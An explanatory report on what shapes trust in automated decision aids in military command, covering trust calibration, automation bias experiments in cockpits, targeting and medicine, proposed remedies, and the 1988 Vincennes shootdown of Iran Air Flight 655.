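# What shapes trust in automated decision aids in military command

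## What decision aids do in command, and how trust in them is measured

A decision aid is software that warns, classifies, ranks or recommends while a person stays formally responsible for the decision. Armed forces have used such software since the early Cold War, when computers began to search radar returns for signs of a missile attack. Newer aids identify aircraft, propose targets and draft intelligence reports. Officers using these aids can act on bad advice or ignore good advice, and in war either mistake can kill people.

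Much of what researchers know about trust in automation comes from aviation, factories and the laboratory, where events repeat and somebody usually finds out who was right. Both conditions are much less common in military command. Four influences on trust recur in command incidents and in relevant experiments. The first is automation bias, which means using an aid's output instead of finding and checking information oneself. The second is novelty, or how unfamiliar a system is to its users. The third is past software failures, which can lower trust, possibly even in systems that never failed. The fourth is public portrayal, or how films, news, officials and sellers depict a technology to people who have not used it.

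### From sensor to commander

In an invented example, a drone photographs a wooded hillside, and one frame out of several thousand shows a lorry under a net. Detection software draws a box around the lorry, and a classifier labels it a rocket launcher with a confidence score of 0.8. Another program matches the label with a radio signal from the same hillside and puts a red symbol on a map. A ranking program places the lorry third on a list of forty possible targets and suggests an artillery battery to strike it. An officer reads the top of the list, perhaps opens the photograph, and sends a proposal to the commander, who approves or refuses it.

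A system has a human "in the loop" when a person must approve an action before it is carried out. Many missile defences do not require this approval. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, describes systems that detect and destroy incoming missiles without human intervention, while a person "on the loop" supervises.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a largely American sample of military decision software and found no two products exactly alike. Their tasks include mapping friendly and enemy forces, pairing targets with weapons, generating courses of action and warning of preparations for war. Several vendors sell one system for all of these tasks. Some build it on a large language model, so an officer can use the same chat window to identify a vehicle and then request a plan to attack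 it. Probasco and colleagues worry that such an interface obscures which tasks have been tested.

Information about uncertainty tends to get lost along the chain. The commander sees a red symbol instead of the classifier's score of 0.8, and never sees the frames in which the detector drew no box. Balis and O'Neill note more generally that software may determine what information people process without showing them what it has left out. An officer who doubts a classification can open one photograph, but checking for missed detections would mean going through thousands of pictures of trees.

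### Trust, reliance and reliability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review from which most later work takes its definitions, distinguishes trust, reliance and reliability, which people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that an aid will help them reach their goal when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's advice or on its silence. Reliability is how often the aid is right under given conditions.

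Lee and See separate attitude from behaviour because trust alone doesn't determine whether someone uses an aid. An officer may trust the classifier but have no time to consult it, or distrust it but follow it anyway because there are forty contacts on the screen and nobody to help. In the experiments they review, operators of a simulated plant leaned towards manual control when they trusted themselves more than the automation. Drivers in a city they knew lost more trust in a car navigation aid after it made errors than drivers in an unfamiliar city did. If the same holds for officers, a commander with thirty years' experience may overrule an aid mainly out of confidence in their own judgement.

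Calibration is the match between how far people rely on an aid and how reliable it is in the conditions at hand. Lee and See define it in terms of trust, but the same comparison works for reliance. They give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept trusting a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost whatever benefit the controllers offered.

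Each piece of advice can be right or wrong, and the officer can follow or reject it.

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

An empty screen counts as advice here because it implies that nothing is wrong. Over-reliance therefore takes two forms. An officer makes an omission error by missing a threat because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error by following a wrong label despite available contrary evidence. Under-reliance is algorithm aversion when the officer knows, or could know, that the aid's judgement is better than their own.

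How often an officer follows an aid is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the aid is. Suppose an officer handles 100 contacts, each either hostile or harmless, and accepts the aid's label for 90 of them. The numbers below are invented, and they assume that her ten rejections catch as many of the aid's errors as possible.

| Labels the aid gets right | Wrong labels she follows | Right labels she rejects |
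|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 30 | 0 |
| 90 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 of 100 | 0 | 9 |

The same habit is heavy over-reliance on the 60 percent aid and mild under-reliance on the 99 percent aid. With the 90 percent aid, her rate matches the aid's accuracy, so perfect decisions are possible but not guaranteed. If she picks her ten rejections at random, she will on average reject nine right labels and keep nine wrong ones, which makes 18 mistakes. Accepting every label would have led to only ten. A matching rate is therefore of little use unless she can also tell which labels deserve doubt. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for a closely related property, how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. One kind of mistake may also be worse than the other. Someone who fears shooting down an airliner more than missing a bomber has good reason to reject more "hostile" labels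 than the accuracy figure alone would suggest.

The phrase "in the conditions at hand" makes the definition hard to apply, because an aid's accuracy can change with the conditions. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Balis and O'Neill cite a 2021 news report about a US Air Force targeting program with a supposed success rate of 90 percent and an actual rate nearer 25 percent. An officer who learned to rely on an aid when it was 90 percent accurate on a training range could later use it abroad at 60 percent accuracy, with no warning on the screen.

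### Where the four influences act

In a later review also titled *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) drew on 127 studies from 2002 to 2013 and sorted the causes of trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust technology, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the task, the workload, the risk and the user's confidence at the time. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system. Some of it forms before first use, through reputation, training and experience with similar systems, and the rest develops as the person watches the system perform.

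Public portrayals influence trust before a person uses a system. They give the system a reputation, and over the years they may also shift the person's disposition to trust; *Remotely seeing is believing* (2026) describes dispositional trust as persistent but open to long-term experience. Hearsay can influence people even when they have contrary evidence in front of them. Lee and See report an experiment in which false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the slowing.

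Novelty affects trust most at first use, when the system has no track record. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that trust can rest on: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). A new user may know only the purpose. In one study they describe, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started out with a high level of faith in it. This suggests that people may trust a new system too much as well as too little, depending on who wrote the description.

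A failure during use directly lowers learned trust, which then recovers gradually. In the studies Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large constant one. In those studies, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar, independent controllers. This is some reason to doubt that a failure in one military system will lower trust in all the others. However, operators in a simulated plant could see which controller had failed, whereas a commander reading about another unit's accident often can't tell which system failed.

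Automation bias fits the layers least well. It occurs during a decision, as when a busy officer accepts the label without checking the photograph, and it can occur no matter how much she says she trusts the system. It is closest to the situational layer because of the role of workload and time pressure. Cockpit experiments have measured it by whether participants miss events or follow wrong advice.

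### Why command is a poor place to learn

An officer needs something like the tally in the invented example to become well calibrated, and command rarely provides one. Balis and O'Neill compare armed forces with financial firms, where trading frequently tests an algorithm's decisions. Armed forces meet their adversaries only occasionally, and the effects of a decision may appear long afterwards, mixed with the effects of other causes. Exercises help, but they only approximate real operations.

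The feedback an officer gets depends on her choice. If she accepts the label "rocket launcher" and the battery fires, the wreck may show whether the label was right, or there may be too little left to tell. If she rejects the label, the vehicle drives away and she may never find out. Lee and See describe the same loop in industrial settings, where people learn little about automation they don't use, so distrust can persist after the automation has improved. People also check automation less often when they trust it highly, and their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. Both patterns appeared in settings with fairly quick feedback. Slower feedback probably makes them worse, but the plant studies did not test this.

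A capable adversary will also try to inject false data or swamp the system with irrelevant data, so an aid that performed well against last month's enemy may do badly against this month's. Some advice is also impossible to check at the time. A staff can often verify where an armoured battalion is, but not whether its commander means to attack. Balis and O’Neill think one can hope for no more than a better inference about such intentions.

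Even the people who build a decision aid may not know how reliable it is. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that, apart from physics-based models, few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated. Predicting where a ballistic missile will land is a physics problem with good data, unlike predicting an uprising, where some uncertainty would remain however much data one collected. Similarly, someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can know that it is fair and still be unable to predict the next toss.

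Missile and cyber defence typically require faster responses than even the most experienced operator can manage, which leaves little time to examine evidence such as a photograph. Algorithms can also accumulate practice faster than the people who work with them. In December 2020 the US Air Force flew a U-2 spy plane on which an algorithm called ARTUµ controlled the sensors and tactical navigation while a human flew the aircraft. The algorithm had gone through more than a million simulated runs in just over a month, and no pilot could have gained comparable experience of working with it.

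People who never use a military decision aid also have to trust it. Balis and O'Neill name four levels of trust: operators, commanders, political leaders and the public. An operator may see the aid fail firsthand, while a minister is more likely to learn of the failure from a briefing and the public from a news story. People at the higher levels therefore base much of their trust on someone else's. Balis and O'Neill illustrate this with an example that doesn't involve AI. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence. The army restored it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random from those the machine had packed. Distrust can also spread between levels, as when Google withdrew from a military contract in 2018 after its employees objected.

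The same paper proposes five "trust points", covering the purpose of the AI, its data, its processing, its outputs and the organisation around it. Balis and O'Neill multiply these together, so zero trust in any one makes the total zero. This is a fair reminder that good software can fail in a bad organisation, but the formula has no measurements behind it. The paper rests on existing literature and interviews, and builds on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a defence technology company. The formula is also hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that over-trusting can be as harmful as under-trusting, because a staff that trusted bad data completely would score very well.

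### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found thirty measures of it in use, which they divide into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals such as heart rate and eye movements.

Researchers most often measure trust with questionnaires. The most cited one has twelve items, including items on whether the system is deceptive and whether it is reliable. Critics have found that it biases answers towards the positive. More often, researchers write their own question, often a single item such as "how much do you trust this system?", which makes results hard to compare across studies. Questionnaires also either interrupt the task or come after it, when people already remember it as more orderly than it was.

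Behavioural measures record what people do. The simplest is the rate at which they agree with the aid, but agreement alone proves little, since an officer and an aid may reach the same answer independently. A better design asks for the person's own judgement first, then shows the aid's, and counts how often the person switches when the two differ. Survey experiments on military target identification use this design. For estimates of a quantity there is a finer version, which Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, describe as the weight of advice:

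weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an intelligence officer estimates that a wood hides 40 tanks, the software estimates 60, and the officer revises her figure to 46. The weight she gave the advice is her shift of 6 divided by the gap of 20, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. Studies of this kind typically find an average of about 0.3, so people favour their own first judgement. But someone who ignores the advice seven times out of ten and adopts it fully the other three also averages 0.3, without ever compromising. When Love and colleagues asked 89 people to judge the proportions of two colours in a display, with advice from a machine, simple averaging described their behaviour best. Estimating colours is very different from command, where some decisions, such as whether to fire, have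 no midpoint.

Checking behaviour is probably the measure closest to automation bias. Researchers record whether people look at the raw information before accepting the advice, and some experiments add a penalty for looking, such as a thirty-second delay. Fewer checks suggest more trust, but they can equally be a sign that the person was busy.

Measures of stated trust and of behaviour disagree mainly because people's reliance on an aid depends on more than their trust in it. Kohn and colleagues point out that people may follow an aid because they are overloaded, and that they become more self-reliant when the risk is high, without changing their opinion of the aid in either case. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) adds that two people can make the same yes-or-no choice while only one of them finds the aid trustworthy. Love and colleagues describe a study of reading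 comprehension with a chatbot in which stated trust and actual behaviour differed so clearly that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox". *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) reports that the two still generally correlate positively, but the strength of the link varies widely, and some research has found it stronger in novel situations and with more complex combat systems.

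In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, published by War on the Rocks, Christianson, Cooke and Stiles Herdt, two serving US officers and a research fellow, see the same gap in the military. They compare a survey in which 82 percent of Americans were at least as wary of AI as excited about it with videos of drivers asleep in partly automated cars. They conclude that armed forces should monitor operators as well as software. The advice may be sound, but the comparison is loose because the wary respondents and the sleeping drivers may not be the same people.

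None of these measures can be used to judge whether trust was calibrated unless we also know whether the advice was right. An experimenter knows this because she set the task. Investigators of a real shootdown or false alarm have to reconstruct it, along with what the officers saw and what they could have checked. By the time investigators ask the officers how much they trusted the system, the officers already know the outcome.

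## Cockpit and targeting experiments on automation bias

An experimenter can make a mostly reliable aid fail at moments chosen in advance and count how many people go along with it. Psychologists working with NASA did this in the 1990s, when airlines were filling cockpits with computers meant to reduce human error. They suspected that the computers also made new errors possible. Other researchers have since used the same method to study targeting and medicine.

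### Students with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing the same simulated flying task with and without an aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest account. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft's symbol passed a marker on the map. Each student faced 100 such events in just over an hour.

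Half of the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid was not completely reliable but the gauges and map always were. The aid stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Silent events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | does not apply |
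| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to flag (omission errors), compared with 3 percent for students working alone. They also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions (commission errors), even though an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

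In the experiment reported in the 1999 article, students with the aid did better over all 100 events than students without it. According to the abstract, people without the aid outperformed people with it, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed. Overall, the aid gained students about eleven correct responses and lost them about six. On these figures, it would have stopped being useful if it had failed at roughly one event in five instead of one in eight. That estimate assumes that people would respond to a less reliable aid in the same way and that all errors matter equally, which they don't in war.

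The students also underestimated the aid's reliability. It alerted them to 94 percent of events, and 94 percent of its instructions were right, but on average they estimated both figures at about 82 percent. They still followed it when it was wrong, a problem that a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed.

### Pilots and a false engine fire

Students working for course credit have little reason to be careful, so it matters whether professionals do better. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a simulator study of airline pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic screens replace most dials. Aviation Today (2000), a trade publication, describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew-alerting display gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire.

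Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember seeing expected cues that had never appeared. This complicates investigations of real incidents, because an officer may sincerely report that her checks found evidence that was never there.

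The false fire on its own doesn't show that the computer was to blame, because pilots might have reacted the same way to a false warning light in an older cockpit. Aviation Today mentions a separate simulator study in which 75 percent of crews whose equipment automatically sensed faults shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of crews with paper checklists.

### Matching weapons with targets

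Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, took the method closer to military command. Eighteen people did a "sensor to shooter" task, matching enemy targets with friendly units that could engage them, with four kinds of aid. An information aid listed the relevant data and left the comparison to the person. Of the three decision aids, one ranked all the possible pairings, one offered a short list and one recommended a single pairing. The aids were right either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

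When the aids were right, people decided faster than they did without them. At 80 percent reliability, errors by any of the three decision aids reduced people's accuracy more than errors by the information aid. At 60 percent reliability, both types of aid reduced accuracy when they were wrong. Rovira and colleagues concluded that designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations should give users information, or tools for inspecting the raw data.

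The ranked list of forty targets in the earlier hillside example is a decision aid in this sense. But the experiment tested only eighteen people on a symbol-matching task, which is limited evidence for redesigning a headquarters. The task also had a correct answer that the experimenters knew, while real targeting often involves choosing between several defensible options.

Newer Tomahawk cruise missiles can receive a new target in flight. If an urgent target appears, a controller supervising several missiles must decide which one to divert, and whether the new target is worth giving up the old one. Software can display the candidates, or it can choose a missile and ask for approval. Cummings (2004) uses this kind of problem in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* to argue against high levels of automation in time-critical command. She argues that people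 tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has produced a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. She would leave repetitive work to the software and keep the operator active in the decision.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites experiments in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and others in which they relied on it less. There may be no single effect across tasks, because studying an ambiguous photograph for an hour is very different from judging a map symbol in ten seconds.

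Workload may also affect how well trust predicts use. In a master's thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, Daly (2002) manipulated both trust and workload in a simulated command task set in information warfare, where an enemy might have tampered with the data. People who trusted the automation more also used it more, but the results suggested that a heavy workload weakened this relationship. If so, asking officers how much they trust a system when their workload is light is a poor way to predict what they will do during an attack.

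### Why people follow wrong advice

Skitka's first explanation, as reported by Aviation Today, is that people are saving effort. Checking a gauge takes attention and nearly always confirms what the aid has already indicated, so after enough confirmations people stop checking. If so, they follow wrong advice because they never see the evidence against it.

People may also defer to the computer as a presumed expert. They see that the gauge reading conflicts with the computer but assume that the computer is right. Showing them the reading would not help, because they have already seen and discounted it.

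Shared responsibility is a more social explanation. People clap less loudly in a group than alone, and they generally put less effort into a task when others share it. Someone who treats the aid as a teammate may leave the monitoring to it, which could lead to omission errors even if they have no special respect for computers.

Skitka tried to separate neglect from deference with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine plane after a loud bang and a smell of smoke. The computer indicated a fault in one engine, and the gauges indicated a fault in the other. Each student made 18 choices as the researchers varied the distance to an airport and the stated reliability of the computer and gauges. A choice for the computer scored +1 and a choice for the gauges −1, so a general preference for computers would have pushed the average above zero. The average was 0.01. Students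 mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 other students, gave an average of −0.01.

People did not generally prefer the computer when they knew what both sources indicated and how reliable each was. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the simulator came from failing to check. This is reasonable evidence against simple deference, but the scenarios told the students what both sources indicated, so they had nothing to check. The scenarios also included reliability figures, which an officer rarely has. If she doesn't know how good the aid is, her belief in its expertise may influence her much more.

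The evidence for shared responsibility comes from the questionnaire in the 80-student experiment. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered after the task, and those who had just made several mistakes by relying on the aid may have been more inclined to say that the aid was supposed to monitor the gauges.

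Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argue that attention is central to automation bias, because a person can look at contrary evidence without taking it in. When an aid wrongly reports a fault, the person expects the instruments to confirm it. She looks at the right instrument, but her attention is on the next task, or she reads the display as the confirmation she expected. She then acts on the wrong advice, believing she has checked it.

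The attention account can explain errors that a wish to save effort cannot. In experiments with simulated process-control plants, where a computer recorded which readings people opened, some people who accepted a false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. They had done the checking. They might have noticed the contradiction and deferred to the aid anyway, but then they should be able to report what the reading was, whereas people who looked at it without taking it in should not. The pilots' false memories fit the attention account, although the pilots may have formed those memories later to make sense of what they had done.

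All of these processes probably occur, in proportions that depend on the task. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that omission errors came from reduced vigilance, while commission errors came from both neglecting information and believing that the aid's judgement was superior. Which process is at work matters greatly to a military staff. A rule requiring officers to open the photograph should help if they haven't been opening it, but it will mainly produce records of completed checks if they open it and see the rocket launcher that the label led them to expect.

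### How a better aid can let more errors through

Operators who often catch an aid's mistakes have a reason to keep checking it. As the aid improves, they catch fewer mistakes and may check less, so they are more likely to miss each mistake that remains. This is consistent with Rovira and colleagues' finding that, at 80 percent reliability, wrong recommendations were more damaging than wrong information.

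Whether the total number of errors rises depends on how far checking falls. Suppose every check catches a wrong recommendation. The share of recommendations that are both wrong and uncaught is then

uncaught errors = share wrong × (1 − share checked)

The figures below are invented.

| Recommendations that are wrong | Recommendations checked | Uncaught errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 80 percent | 4 |
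| 5 percent | 10 percent | 4.5 |
| 1 percent | none | 1 |

Improving the aid's accuracy from 80 to 95 percent makes the result slightly worse, because staff check its output far less. At 99 percent, staff can stop checking and still let through fewer errors than before. But they then catch none of the aid's remaining errors, and may all forget how to recognise one.

Automation bias also depends on how hard it is to check the aid's advice. In *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies and also found the bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. Many researchers had held that it occurs only when several tasks compete for attention. An intelligence analyst assessing one report without distractions may therefore still be prone to it.

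A run of good advice can have a similar effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

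### Whether "bias" is the right word

Following an aid that is nearly always right may be sensible. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that missing a fault does not prove that an operator was complacent. Nobody can watch every instrument all the time, so even an operator who divided their attention as well as possible would miss some faults. To establish complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator checked less often than they should have.

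A simple calculation shows what "should have" involves. Let *p* be the chance that the aid is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal it, *L* the loss from acting on the error and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the aid is wrong once in a hundred times, a check reveals nine errors in ten, and checking takes a minute. Checking is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than about 111 minutes of the officer's time. Avoiding artillery fire on a school bus is clearly worth that much, while avoiding a misfiled routine report probably is not. Checking is harder to justify when other decisions are waiting. A crew deciding whether to fire a Patriot air-defence missile may lose the chance of an interception by looking again.

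The objection holds against conclusions drawn from error counts alone, but it is weaker against the original experiments. The students knew that the gauges were always right and could check them by glancing at another part of the same screen. Treating the aid as a prompt to check the gauges would have worked better than either obeying it blindly or working without it. The pilots broke a rule they endorsed. Both groups therefore checked too little by a standard they knew or accepted.

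Many military cases are harder to judge because nobody knows *p* and the officer who saves time by not checking doesn't bear the loss. Automation bias can then be reasonable for the officer, which makes the word "bias" a little unfair, but it is still bad for the people near the target.

### Doctors and language models

Much of the newer evidence comes from medicine, where the participants are professionals, not students, doing work they know. *Automation Bias: A Systematic Review* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) found that erroneous advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26 percent compared with having no aid. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that Goddard and colleagues favoured measuring automation bias by how often clinicians switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice.

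Professional experience may reduce automation bias more than the cockpit studies imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. In many of the nine, online workers did tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts on realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence or none. Officers are more like these experts than the online workers, but the pilots in the cockpit studies were also experts, and nearly all of them shut down the engine.

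*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received its ordinary advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 73 percent in the group given errors and 85 percent in the other. Today's models make fewer such errors on their own, but the trial measured how doctors respond to errors, and that may not have improved.

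*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, clinicians felt more confident and less burdened, even in cases where they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. Confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. If the same thing happened in a headquarters, a commander who asked her intelligence officer how sure he was would get a misleading answer.

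*Augmentation or erosion?* treats it as plausible that fluent wording makes people more likely to follow wrong advice, but notes that the studies it identified had not tested this directly. A fair test would give people the same wrong advice as a paragraph and as a bare label, and compare how many followed it.

### Which remedies work

Attempts to reduce automation bias by holding people accountable have had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, students made fewer errors when researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on airline pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to report feeling accountable. Perhaps professionals already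 feel most of the accountability that an experimenter could impose. The same may be true of commanders, whose careers depend on such decisions.

In Skitka's crew experiment, pairs and individuals did not differ significantly in errors of omission or commission. The 144 students, working alone or in pairs, missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the automated aid failed to flag, or 31 percent. Two people who each missed 31 percent independently would together miss only about 10 percent. The co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch instruments, a divided workload somewhat like a staff officer's. Having two people approve a target may therefore provide much less than two independent checks.

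The same experiment tested training. Telling students that they *must* verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. Students who were taught about automation bias and its two kinds of error made 2.59 commission errors out of six, against 3.84 with the usual training, but their omission errors did not fall. A trained person can be suspicious of a wrong instruction, but when the aid is silent, nothing prompts her to check.

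Letting people experience an aid's failures during training seems better than only warning them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training checked the aid more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could fail. Military exercises could easily do this by planting false labels, but officers might overcorrect and begin to reject good advice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that early interactions strongly shape later behaviour, so the timing of the planted failures probably matters.

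Explanations are the remedy software developers propose most often. *Exploring Automation Bias in Human-AI Collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations may make a system more acceptable without making people's decisions more accurate. Complicated or misleading explanations can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance if they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone. For example, a box around the supposed launch tube lets an officer see at once that it is a log, while a paragraph on why the vehicle is "consistent with" a rocket launcher gives her more to read without giving her anything new to check.

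*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. An analyst could identify the vehicle first and then open the software's label. This is practical for a few important photographs, but not for the thousands of frames that the software is meant to spare people from viewing, so it does little to prevent missed targets.

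Some of these measures are beyond the user's control. Georgetown University's CSET report *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces causes and remedies to technical design and organisations as well as users. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself make it safe, and can add to the load on someone already under stress. She thinks armed forces could do better than companies because they control how their users train and which procedures they follow. Sometimes the right procedure is not to intervene. The US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy can justify that rule from many similar launches, but a commander choosing a target may have no comparable record.

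## Air defence: the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

An air defence crew may have only a few minutes to decide whether an aircraft is hostile. The crew usually cannot see the aircraft and gets most of its information through a computer. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computer had tracked the airliner accurately from take-off, but the crew made too little use of that information. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after their computers showed enemy missiles that did not exist.

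### Seven minutes on the *Vincennes*

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system that combines a long-range radar with computers that track many aircraft at once and control the ship's missiles. The US Navy had sent the ship to the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war, when American warships were escorting tankers. On the morning of 3 July 1988 it was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later two missiles from the *Vincennes* destroyed the Airbus and killed all 290 people on board.

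Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, whose report the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team could compare the crew's testimony with the ship's computer tapes, which recorded the aircraft's position, height and transponder replies. The table uses local time and nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
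|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | New contact at 47 miles, 900 feet | Began tracking it |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Announced that it was an F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain held fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began reporting a descent |
| 10:24:05 | 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | Captain turned the firing key |
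| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | Missiles hit |

The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after he first heard of a possible air threat. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear threw books and loose equipment around the control room. He held fire as the aircraft passed the 20-mile mark because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. The pilots did not answer the ship's radio warnings, but it was unclear which aircraft the warnings were for. Fogarty also thought the pilots were probably too busy with the climb to monitor the distress frequency.

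### How an airliner became an F-14

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a warship sends a radio query to an aircraft, whose transponder automatically replies with a code. Only military aircraft reply in Mode II, but both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 replied in Mode III with the code 6760 throughout its flight, and the Aegis tracking computer recorded no other reply from it.

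The sailor responsible for identifying aircraft used a separate display, which picked up replies only from a distance he had selected. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the listening distance stayed at the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground had probably replied in Mode II with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The sailor attributed the reply to the airliner.

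Another operator then labelled the contact "F-14" on one of the large screens that the senior officers were watching. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that this entry amounted to a "positive, authoritative identification". The screen did not show that the label depended on a single brief reply, so the commander could not see the uncertainty, as with the lorry in the earlier example. A sailor's mistake gained authority because it appeared on a computer display.

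Another display made the flight look stranger than it was. The large screen showed the civil air route as a single line, although the route was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was well inside the route, three or four miles from its centre, but Rogers had seen airliners keep close to the centreline and considered the deviation suspicious. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

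The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an operation around the Fourth of July. During a naval battle in April, Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield. In the month before the shootdown, American ships had challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners.

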